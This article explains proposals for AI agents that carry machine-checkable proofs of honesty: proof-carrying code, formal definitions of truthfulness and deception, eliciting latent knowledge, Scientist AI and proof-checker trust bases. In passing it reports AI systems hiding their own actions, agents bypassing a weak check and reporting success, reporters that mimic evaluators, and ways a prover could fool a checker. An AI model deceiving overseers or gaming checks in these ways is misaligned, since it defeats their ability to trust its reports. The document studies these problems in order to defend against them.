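# Formally Verified Honest Agents: Can People Check Proofs That AI Systems Supply?

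## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A formally verified honest agent is a proposed kind of AI system that comes with a mathematical proof of its honesty, written so that a computer can check every step. Honesty here means, roughly, that the agent asserts only what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs in others. Under the proposal, an AI system, possibly one that nobody trusts, supplies an agent, an action or an answer, along with a proof that this output has some stated property. A small program checks the proof, and people then read the proved statement and judge whether it is the one they wanted. If this works, they do not need to understand the system that produced the proof or believe anything it tells them about itself.

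People usually check whether an AI system is honest by testing it, and tests do find dishonesty. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal alignment tests. Rai (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the system showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its own actions. Tests cannot show that such behaviour is absent, because they only sample what a system does. An agent that reports truthfully in ten thousand trials may still report falsely afterwards, especially if it can tell a trial from real use. A proof covers every case allowed by its environment model, which is the formal description of the agent's surroundings that the proof assumes.

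### A small program and its proof

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact rules, of what a program must do or must never do. For example, a program might receive a whole number x and return x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. Its specification could be that, for every whole number x, the result is not negative and equals either x or −x.

A formal proof is a derivation in which a computer can check every step against fixed rules. The proof here has two cases. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is positive. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so a few lines cover infinitely many inputs.

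Even this proof can mislead. If the specification lacked its second half, a program that always returns 0 would provably satisfy it. The proof also assumes that whole numbers can be any size, but most computers store them in 64 bits, which limits them to the range from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. The lowest number in that range has no positive counterpart, and negating it typically gives the same negative number. The program therefore violates the specification on one input out of about 18 billion billion. Random testing would almost certainly miss this input, and the proof misses it because its environment model leaves out the machine's arithmetic. If the environment model included 64-bit arithmetic, the proof would fail at the second case, which would lead the programmer to the fault.

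Proofs about real programs run to thousands or millions of lines, and people write and check them in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. Most of a proof assistant consists of tactics, tools that help to find proofs, and these may be large, complex and full of bugs. But tactics must produce a complete proof in a simple core language, and only the kernel, a small separate part of the proof assistant, can accept that proof. The Lean reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system. The Rocq manual states the principle under its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion, which is to keep the code that must be trusted small and well delimited, however complex the rest becomes.

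The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish its claim: the specification, the kernel, any translators between languages, and the hardware. More ambitious claims require a larger trusted base. A proof about a program written in Lean requires trust only in the kernel, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who extends the conclusion to the compiled program must also trust the compiler.

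### Finding a proof and checking one

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so a blind search for a long proof would never finish in practice. Checking a finished proof requires only one pass, comparing each step with the rules. Metamath, a proof system with a deliberately simple language, has a checker that is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

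Better search helps a great deal but doesn't change this. If a prover can split a proof of length 2n into two independent halves, it has 2^n + 2^n candidates to search instead of 2^(2n). With n = 20, that is about two million instead of a trillion. Knowing where to split takes mathematical judgement, which language models have become good at supplying. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems given both the code and its specification proved the code correct in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When the AI system also had to write the code, the success rate was 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

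In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) compare the gap between finding a proof and checking one to the P versus NP question, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. They acknowledge that the comparison is an intuition. Checking is also quick only relative to the length of the proof, which can be very long.

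The prover can therefore be anyone, since the kernel accepts valid proofs and rejects flawed ones regardless of who supplied them. A deceptive system that wants its work accepted can supply a real proof, which is what people asked for. Otherwise, it has to exploit a fault in the trusted base or prove a weaker statement than its readers think it has proved. Most of the difficulties in the proposal involve preventing these two kinds of deception.

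### Proof-carrying code

The idea of delivering a program with its own proof comes from research on operating systems in the 1990s. An operating system sometimes has to run fast machine code from a source its designers have no reason to trust. A digital signature identifies the code's author, but Necula (1997) observed in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even trusted authors make errors and occasionally act maliciously. Checks during execution are safer but slow the program down. Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, instead required the author to supply a proof that the code is safe.

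In Necula's scheme, the recipient of the code, called the consumer, publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each. It also defines an interface, which specifies what the program may assume when it starts and what must hold when it returns control. A mechanical procedure uses the policy and the program text to compute the obligation, the logical statement that the code's author, called the producer, must prove. Necula calls this statement the verification condition. The producer sends the code and proof together. The consumer recomputes the obligation from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the consumer runs the program with no further safety checks.

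The consumer computes the obligation, so the producer cannot substitute an easier one. This also protects against tampering, because altered code normally produces a new obligation that the old proof doesn't fit, and an altered proof is normally invalid. In the rare case where altered code and an altered proof pass together, the new code also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, work through a program of seven instructions. An operating system keeps a table in which each user has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. The user's program receives the address of its own entry, r0. It may read the tag at r0 and the data word at r0 + 8, and it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The program adds one to the data word when the tag permits. Its instructions do this in a roundabout way, with the tag's address computed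 as (r0 + 8) − 8, in order to show that hand-optimised code causes no trouble. Working backwards from the last instruction, the procedure arrives at this obligation, which must hold for every r0 and every state of memory that the policy allows:

- the addresses r0 + 8 and (r0 + 8) − 8 are readable;
- if the tag at (r0 + 8) − 8 is not zero, then r0 + 8 is writable.

The policy already grants nearly all of this. The proof must still show that (r0 + 8) − 8 equals r0. This is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but in 64-bit arithmetic it holds only if r0 was a valid 64-bit value. The policy therefore includes that as an assumption, and the proof has to cite it. The checker, about five pages of C code, took 1.4 milliseconds to validate the result.

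Necula and Lee then built four packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which network traffic an application receives. Their prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof when it needed no human help. The checker was several thousand times faster, taking roughly 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than standard interpreted ones. They named automating the search for proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use, and AI has since begun to remove it.

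Their guarantee was narrow, though. The policy limited which memory a filter could touch and ensured that it would stop, but it placed no condition on what the filter returned. A filter that let through all the wrong packets would still have passed. An agent's honesty depends on its output, so verifying it requires finding a policy that constrains that output.

### From safe programs to safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extended the scheme from small programs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most tasks. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Omohundro a researcher at Beneficial AI Research. They divide the work of producing proof-carrying code between AI and people. AI discovers the algorithms and knowledge a task requires, writes the code, and proves that the code meets the specification, but it never writes the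 proof checker. People write the specification, with AI helping them see what they have left out.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a neural network learn how to do something, that an AI system turn what it learned into ordinary code, and that only the code be put into use. They consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They argue that the strength of neural networks lies in learning. Training works because small changes to a network's parameters produce gradual changes in its output, which gives the training procedure a direction to follow. That property is no longer needed after training, and ordinary software could in principle run the same algorithm as efficiently.

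The argument depends on extracting a trained network's knowledge and turning it into code. *Provably safe systems* concedes that a system able to do this with all of its own knowledge may have to be an AGI already, which could be too late. It instead proposes having another AI system extract the algorithms by mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Two years later, Tegmark still presented it as a conjecture that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. If a large share can't be extracted, the verified program will be safer but less capable than the network, and developers will have a reason to deploy the network instead.

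The plan therefore also needs enforcement. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard for "provably compliant hardware", meaning chips and machines that run code only after checking a proof that it complies with their specifications. The specifications would be stricter where the risk is greater. In Necula's scheme, the consumer that checked the proof was a single operating system. Here, every sufficiently powerful computer would have to check proofs, and eventually so would DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. That would require far wider political agreement than proof-carrying code ever did.

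On this basis, Tegmark and Omohundro make their boldest claim, that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that a safety property with no proof must have some way of failing. But a requirement never to lie first needs a formal definition of lying. One of the requirements they describe as well specified is that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, which the computer can check internally. Whether an assertion is a lie, by contrast, depends on what the speaker believes and what the words mean to the listener. Neither comes with a ready-made formal description, so "never lies" is still a goal for the programme.

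*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was not convinced that provably safe AGI is even feasible. He noted that a proof about a system acting in the physical world rests on current physics and could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. He also suspected that any design simple enough to prove safe would need infeasible amounts of computation. His objections apply much more strongly to a proof that an entire AGI will always treat people well than to a proof that a particular program, on a particular type of processor, never sends a message that contradicts its records. How much the proposal can achieve depends on how much of honesty can be expressed as narrow statements like the second.

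### What can carry a proof

Necula attached proofs to whole programs, and this approach still has the strongest record. One proof covers every run of the program. The method has been applied to widely used software. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers used AI agents to verify the compiled cryptographic code of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks.

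A proof can also be about a trained neural network itself, showing that for every input in some set, the output has a given property. This approach would suit the AI systems that people actually use, but Tegmark and Omohundro thought it too messy.

A third option is to leave the agent unverified and require a proof for each action. Ciliberto and colleagues have the agent submit a proof with every request to use a tool, for example to make a payment or a booking. If the contract sets a total budget, the agent must prove that a payment, including fees, stays within it. A checking program runs the request only if the proof is valid, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the software around it and the formal descriptions of what the tools do in the world.

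The smallest thing an AI system can supply a proof for is a single answer. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system that settled nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, with a machine checking the proofs. A reader can accept such an answer without judging the system's character. The proof shows that the answer is true but not that the system is honest, because a system can give a true answer that it does not believe, or choose which true answers to give in order to mislead.

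For any of these carriers, the guarantee depends on six conditions. Someone has to express honesty as a formal statement. The checker has to withstand a prover that is trying to fool it. The logic has to permit the proof, which it may not when a system reasons about itself or its successors. Current techniques have to be able to handle the carrier, whether it is a program, a network, an action or an answer. A person has to be able to read the statement and notice what is missing. Finally, the environment model has to match the world, a problem central to the research programme known as guaranteed safe AI.

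Failures along this chain have already happened in ordinary software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI coding agents that wrote security programs and proved them correct in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. One program derived cryptographic keys with elements in the wrong order and still met every proof obligation. Another, an encoder, worked for only one of the parameter sets it should have handled. In another case, the agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

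## Turning honesty into a statement that can be proved

A proof checker needs an exact statement, and researchers have not settled what honesty means for an AI system even in ordinary language. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) describes two competing usages, one in which an honest system admits the limits of its knowledge and another in which it stays objective and clear with its users. Neither is close to a formal specification. Suppose a company's purchasing agent, an AI system that orders and pays for goods, reports to a manager, "I paid invoice 17, 240 euros." One could try to prove that the report is true, that the agent believes it, or that the agent is not using it to mislead the manager. A proof of one does not establish the others.

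### Truth, belief and deception

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties, each of which covers every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is always truthful, because stating S implies believing S, which implies that S is true. A truthful system may still be dishonest. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four cases by whether a statement is true and whether the agent believes it. If an agent reports that it paid invoice 17 and believes that it did, the report is an "objective truth" when the payment went through and an "erroneous truth" when the bank rejected it. If the agent doesn't believe that it paid, the same report is an "objective lie"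 when no payment went through and an "erroneous lie" when one did without the agent's knowledge. An auditor who checked only the bank account would accept the erroneous lie, although the agent was dishonest, and reject the erroneous truth, although the agent was honest.

The formula for honesty also leaves out deception through true statements. The agent might know that the goods never arrived, pay invoice 17 anyway, and report only the payment so that the manager assumes the order is complete. Evans and colleagues place this under "broad truthfulness", which they consider too vague to serve as a standard.

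Deception does have a formal definition, which Ward and colleagues gave in 2023 for structural causal games. These are diagrams of what influences what, in which some variables are players' decisions and others are their payoffs. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

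1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes φ, and φ is false;
3. the signaller does not believe φ.

Belief and intention here refer only to behaviour. A player believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. A player intends an outcome if it would have been content with some other policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

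Sahbane and colleagues test the definition on a small war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Its best policy is always to defend. A weak signaller that defends scores 2, because the target assumes it is strong and doesn't attack. A weak signaller that retreated would be attacked and score 1.

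Suppose the signaller is weak in some round, and let φ be "the signaller is strong". The target holds back but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes φ. The weak signaller would retreat and score 3 if the target were certain to hold back, so its reason for defending is to prevent the attack. The signaller doesn't believe φ, so all three conditions hold.

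The last condition holds because the signaller defends whatever its type, so under the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has just observed that strength. The same test could lead the definition to class an honest error as deception, because an agent that sincerely holds a false view also counts as not believing it if the agent would have acted the same way without that view.

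Because the definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check whether a policy meets it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that tries every possible setting of the game, and during training they accepted a new policy only if it passed. In both of their games, the agent learned the best non-deceptive policy. They also tried removing the agent's influence on the target during training. This failed in the second game because the agent could earn points only by informing the target, so without influence it had nothing to learn. The check worked because the games had a single time step and few settings, and the target's policy never changed.

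The definition also covers the purchasing agent's true but misleading report. Let φ be "the goods for invoice 17 have arrived", and suppose the manager reorders from the supplier because they assume φ is true. If the agent reported the payment to prompt the reorder and knew that φ was false, it deceived the manager. Proving that an agent never does this would require listing the relevant propositions in advance and formally describing how the manager makes decisions. Companies can realistically write rules only about simpler things.

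### Four rules for the purchasing agent

Let t count the agent's steps, i stand for an invoice number and x for an amount. Each of these specifications applies to every t, i and x:

- (a) The ledger rule: report(t, i, x) → entry(s, i, x) for some s < t. Every report of a payment follows a confirmed ledger entry for the same invoice and amount.
- (b) The reporting rule: pay(t, i, x) → report(s, i, x) for some s from t to t + k. The agent reports every payment within k steps of making it.
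- (c) The truth rule: report(t, i, x) → paid(t, i, x). When the agent reports a payment, the money has left the company's bank account.
- (d) The belief rule: report(t, i, x) → B(t, paid(t, i, x)). When the agent reports a payment, it believes that the money has left the account.

The table applies the rules to four kinds of dishonest behaviour.

| Behaviour | Ledger rule | Reporting rule | Truth rule | Belief rule |
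|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: the agent pays invoice 17 and reports nothing | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Selective truth: it pays invoices 17 and 18 and reports only 17 | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| False ledger: it pays nothing, enters a payment in the ledger and reports it | passes | passes | fails | fails, unless the agent believes its own entry |
| Misleading implication: it pays and reports invoice 17, knowing that the goods never came | passes | passes | passes | passes |

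The ledger rule refers to two records on the company's own machines, the messages and the ledger. A program can check past reports by looking up each one, and a proof can also cover all future reports. Suppose every report has to pass through one routine, which looks for the matching entry and blocks the message if there is none. The rule holds before the first step, because there are no reports yet, and no later step can break it. This is true even if the rest of the agent is dishonest, but the agent could still get a false report through by writing the matching entry itself. The specification therefore also has to require that only the code receiving the bank's confirmations can write confirmed entries.

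The proof also needs an exact definition of a report. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) extends this logic with a predicate for business concepts, so that a rule can refer to, say, any invoice. Software determines whether the predicate applies by extracting the relevant items from the agent's state, through recognising names in text or parsing structured output. This software is therefore part of the trusted base. If the agent writes "17 is settled apart from the last 40 euros" and the software records a full payment, the proof covers a report the agent didn't make. A fixed form with fields for the invoice and the amount avoids this problem.

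The reporting rule refers to the agent's payments and messages, and a program can check both. Without the limit of k steps, no finite log could show a violation, because the report might still come. But as written, if the agent pays invoice 17 twice within k steps, one report after the second payment satisfies the rule for both. Giving each payment its own number fixes this. The rule also covers only the actions listed as payments, so an agent that buys a voucher and sends it to the supplier may not have to report it.

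The truth rule refers to the bank account, which programs on the company's machines cannot observe directly and only receive messages about. A proof therefore has to assume that every confirmed entry corresponds to a real payment. The truth rule then follows from the ledger rule, because a report implies an entry and an entry implies a payment. The proof does not show whether a ledger matches the bank, which is a question about the environment model.

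Evans and colleagues recommend standards of truthfulness rather than honesty because an evaluator can judge a statement without knowing what the system believes. But the evaluator has to know the truth, which is easy for a claim about a payment of 240 euros and much harder for a claim that a supplier is reliable. They therefore propose to penalise "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A human adjudicator could apply this standard, but a program could not check it without a formal account of what counts as negligent.

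### Where a learned system keeps its beliefs

For some systems, the belief rule is as exact as the others. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) gives a standard definition of its belief symbol, B. In each state of the world, the agent considers a certain set of states possible, and it believes a proposition if that proposition is true in all of them. If the agent considers it possible that the bank has paid invoice 17 but also that the payment is still pending, it does not believe that the invoice is paid.

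A program can check whether an assertion is honest if the agent keeps its beliefs in an explicit list. Icard and colleagues built a checker that takes this list as input and classes an assertion as honest if its content follows from the listed beliefs. They used it to study corrections. In their example, a legal assistant relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. They prove that a duty of honesty that applies only at the moment of speaking never requires the assistant to correct the mistake.

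The belief rule for the purchasing agent has the same gap. If the bank returns the payment the next day, the agent can say nothing and still satisfy the rule. Icard and colleagues add a duty of "persistent honesty", which forbids letting someone keep believing an assertion that the speaker no longer believes. In their tests, this duty required a correction even after the deadline had passed, while a rule that weighed only consequences stopped requiring one once it was too late to prevent harm.

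A neural network has no such list, and nobody has a general method for working out from its numbers which states of the world it considers possible. The standard logic also fits learned systems badly. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) sets out the logic's usual axioms, under which agents know every logical consequence of what they know and never believe a contradiction. A language model might read forty ledger lines correctly and still add them up wrong. Under the usual semantics it believes the correct total, so reporting the wrong one would count as dishonest, even though the model only miscalculated.

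Some evidence suggests that networks contain something like beliefs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews studies in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were correct. In other studies, signals inside a network predicted whether a generated claim was true even when the text was misleading. Researchers could make the specification exact by replacing "the agent believes it paid" with "this signal is above 0.9". But a proof, if anyone could find one for a large network, would only be about the signal, and people would still have to judge whether the signal amounts to belief.

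Enforcing the belief rule could also make that judgement harder. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid a charge of dishonesty by building a system too opaque to have identifiable beliefs. Training that rewards both honesty and certain false statements could also produce "strategic delusion", in which the system comes to believe those statements. The purchasing agent would then believe its own false ledger. They also compare networks of AI systems to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something other staff know is false. If one component makes payments and another writes reports, the second may believe its reports even though the first has the bank's rejection notice.

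### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the gap between what a system knows and what it reports into a research problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is to train it to report the tampering.

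The purchasing agent shows why that is hard. Suppose the agent reads the bank's raw messages and an auditor sees only a ledger screen. The auditor trains the agent by asking whether it paid various invoices and rewarding correct answers, using only cases that the auditor can judge with certainty. The agent could learn to report what it knows from the bank's messages, which researchers call direct translation. Or it could learn to report what the auditor would conclude from the screen, which they call human simulation. Both methods give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same rewards. Their answers differ when the bank rejects a payment but the screen still shows it as confirmed, which is when the auditor needs the agent's knowledge.

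ARC invited proposals for telling the two apart. One family of proposals assumed that a human simulator makes less use of the system's internal state, so training could reward answers that vary with that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with what the human sees, then describe that situation. Its answers then depend on the internal state without revealing the information that state holds about the actual situation. Where human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, this trick is also simpler and faster than translation.

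The problem was still open in 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated it formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment as a causal diagram and the agent's beliefs as a second diagram with the same variables. They define an answer as honest if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's diagram, given what the agent has observed. By this definition, a purchasing agent that puts the chance of a completed payment at 51% can honestly answer "paid", though a manager would probably assume the agent was more certain than that.

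Friedl and colleagues prove a hopeful result first. In suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to infer the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding truth would then seem to be a way to train honesty. Their other theorems show how this can fail:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up reporting what the evaluator would conclude.
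- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reports the evaluator's conclusions, as long as the method accepts any agent that performs well in training.

The second theorem proves that an outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the agents that fit the data than others, and they might tend to produce honest ones. ARC's remark that human simulation can be the simpler solution is a reason to doubt that they do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it during use for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. If the evaluators still judge only the model's outputs, the theorem would seem to apply to this method too.

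Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest that interpretability methods could supply feedback that behaviour alone does not. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* identifies the mapping between an AI system's picture of the world and a human's as the core difficulty, so the impossibility theorems concern an easier version of the problem. A proof of the belief rule would have to identify the agent's beliefs from its internals, which training on behaviour cannot do.

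### An honest predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the organisation LawZero, proposes a definition of honesty that doesn't require locating a system's beliefs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Its answers are judged against the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a starting assumption (the prior) and a fixed set of data. By this definition, a predictor is honest to the extent that it approximates the posterior and does not use its answers to influence what happens next. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

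The training data separate facts from claims. Direct measurements and proved theorems enter as facts, and almost everything else enters as a record that somebody said something. The agent's report would become "the purchasing agent stated on 3 May that it had paid invoice 17", and the predictor would estimate from all the evidence whether it had paid. People can then ask whether the invoice was paid, and the answer should not simply repeat what the agent would say.

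Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a supplier will fail may scare off customers and so come true. If developers scored forecasts against later events and kept the best predictors, they would select for forecasts that bring themselves about. Bengio and colleagues train on a fixed dataset instead. They formalise the requirement as a symmetry condition that relabelling futures the prior treats as equally likely must leave the training process unchanged. In one of their examples, a number moves left or right and the predictions affect its path. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards a target on one side of zero, but it could still steer the number towards zero, because that target is symmetric.

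Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm to block risky answers. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even behind this guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set threshold, compared with giving no answers at all. The proof groups predictors into bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers depart from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem is:

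probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C times the share before, which is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the limit would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

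Everything therefore depends on C and R, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their illustration, harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail makes 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and were independent of the others, the chance of them all occurring would be 10^−20,000. They note that the theorem does not assume independence, but the tiny probability in the illustration depends on it. Errors in a neural network can share a cause. A single learned feature that lowers the estimated risk of a certain kind of message could produce all 10,000 errors. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would have to be accidental.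 They expect that adversarial testing could refute a claim that R is small, but not confirm it.

The guarantee also assumes that the prior and the data were not built to steer the outcome, and that the guardrail is adequate when it uses the exact posterior. The posterior must capture the relevant dangers, which depends on what is in the data. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims should achieve, but give no algorithm for it. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions among several predictors.

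Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that their design partly mitigates the problem of latent knowledge, because the predictor must express its reasoning as explicit statements and assign each a probability. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that it can't express this way, but argue that the safety theorem doesn't depend on fully solving the problem. The disagreement depends on what the predictor learns to mean by "invoice 17 was paid". If it means the payment itself, people can ask about facts that no human has checked. But if it means something closer to "informed people would say that invoice 17 was paid", the predictor is again simulating human judgments, now phrased as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because that meaning explains more of the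 data more compactly. They present this as an assumption to be tested by experiment.

Even if every assumption held, the result would differ from proof-carrying code. The theorem concerns the probability that a training process goes wrong. It doesn't provide a certificate for the particular predictor that training produces, so someone who received that predictor from an untrusted developer would have no proof to check.

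### Weaker properties with exact definitions

Some useful parts of honesty can be specified without an account of belief. One is faithfulness to a log, which combines the ledger rule and the reporting rule and closes the gaps in them. Each payment gets its own number. Every report must match exactly one confirmed entry, every entry must lead to exactly one report within k steps, and the agent must have no means of writing or deleting entries. If the bank reverses a payment, the specification can also require the agent to report the reversal within k steps. These requirements give the manager most of what persistent honesty would provide, and a program can check them against the records. They prevent the agent from staying silent about recorded payments, reporting them selectively or making false entries.

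Provenance extends this to claims that combine several entries. Suppose the agent reports that it paid a supplier 1,340 euros in May. The report would carry a certificate listing the payment entries, and a checker would confirm that they exist and add up to the total. The checker must also confirm that the list includes every payment to that supplier in May, since otherwise the agent could choose the entries that suit it. When a claim comes from an outside party, the certificate can establish only who made it. A program can verify the provenance of "The supplier's message of 3 May states that the goods arrived" but not of "the goods arrived", so the agent would have to use the first wording, much as in Bengio's training data.

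A third property is that the agent must give every reader the same report. Let report(L, r) be the message that the agent produces from ledger L for reader r. Then report(L, r₁) = report(L, r₂) must hold for every ledger and every pair of readers. Computer scientists call this kind of property non-interference. It addresses Evans and colleagues' concern that an AI system could lie to the people who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth, so that nobody able to notice the lie ever sees it. If r instead records whether the agent is being tested, the same formula rules out reports that are accurate only during tests.

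Non-interference compares two possible runs of the agent, so a log of one run cannot show that it holds. That takes a proof about the reporting code, covering everything the code can read, including the clock and the address it sends the message to. An agent that told every reader the same lie would satisfy non-interference, so a useful specification would also require reports to be faithful to the log. The misleading report about the missing goods would still meet both requirements unless the log included deliveries and the specification required the agent to report them.

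## How a proof is checked and what the checker rests on

Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent submits its reporting routine with a proof of the ledger rule, which requires a matching confirmed entry before the agent reports any payment. The company could check the proof with a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, in which a small kernel checks a complete derivation. It could instead use a program verifier such as Verus, which works on Rust programs. Verus turns what must be proved into logical queries and passes them to Z3, a large automated solver. Verus usually needs much less written proof, but the company must trust much more software.

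### From submission to verdict

In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the statement it proves is the expression's type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B, and returns (b, a). The kernel computes that the returned pair has the type "B and A" and compares this with the type given in the theorem. A proof of the ledger rule would be a much larger expression, but the kernel would check it the same way, one part at a time.

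Lean first has to build this expression from the submitted text. A submission can contain its own tactics, which are programs that run on the company's machine during the build. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator when the submitter may be dishonest. The company writes one file containing the statement, and the submitter supplies another containing the proof. Comparator builds the submitter's file in a sandbox that limits what the code can access, exports the finished expression, confirms that it proves the company's statement, and runs it through the kernel again.

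According to the tool's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the verdict assumes that the kernel is correct, the sandbox works, the submitter controls no other file, and the company has not already compiled the submission. If the company had compiled it, the submitted code could have changed the company's own statement. The tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, adds a safeguard against a known vulnerability in the sandbox.

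Isabelle instead protects its theorems with a special data type, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. Isabelle normally discards the proof steps once the theorem exists. Lean keeps the whole expression, so a second program can check the proof again more easily.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Verus checks a Rust program. The programmer adds conditions to the program, and Verus translates it through two intermediate languages into queries for z3. For the ledger rule, z3 would in effect look for a state in which the routine sends a report without a matching entry. If z3 reports "satisfiable", it can return such a state for the programmer to inspect. If it reports "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program. An "unsatisfiable" result gives the programmer nothing to inspect, and z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs, which are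 faults that can make it confirm something false.

The trusted bases of the two designs differ most in the software that decides the verdict.

| What must be right | Lean with comparator | Verus with z3 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | the specification and its definitions | the specification and any assumptions left unproved in the code |
| Preparation | the sandbox and the tools that export and compare proofs | the translation from Rust to queries, and Verus's standard library |
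| The verdict | the kernel, the runtime system it runs on and its arithmetic library | z3 |
| The running program | Lean's compiler, if the claim covers compiled code | the Rust compiler |
| The machine | hardware and operating system | hardware and operating system |

### A certificate checked by hand

A solver can remove itself from this list by supplying a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. The simplest certificates concern clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Here are four clauses about two statements, x and y, each either true or false:

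1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

There are only four combinations of truth values to try, and each one breaks a clause. With 300 statements there would be 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A certificate avoids trying them. In the format known as LRAT, each step names the earlier clauses it needs, in the order in which the checker should use them:

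5. x, from clauses 1 and 2
6. contradiction, from clauses 5, 3 and 4

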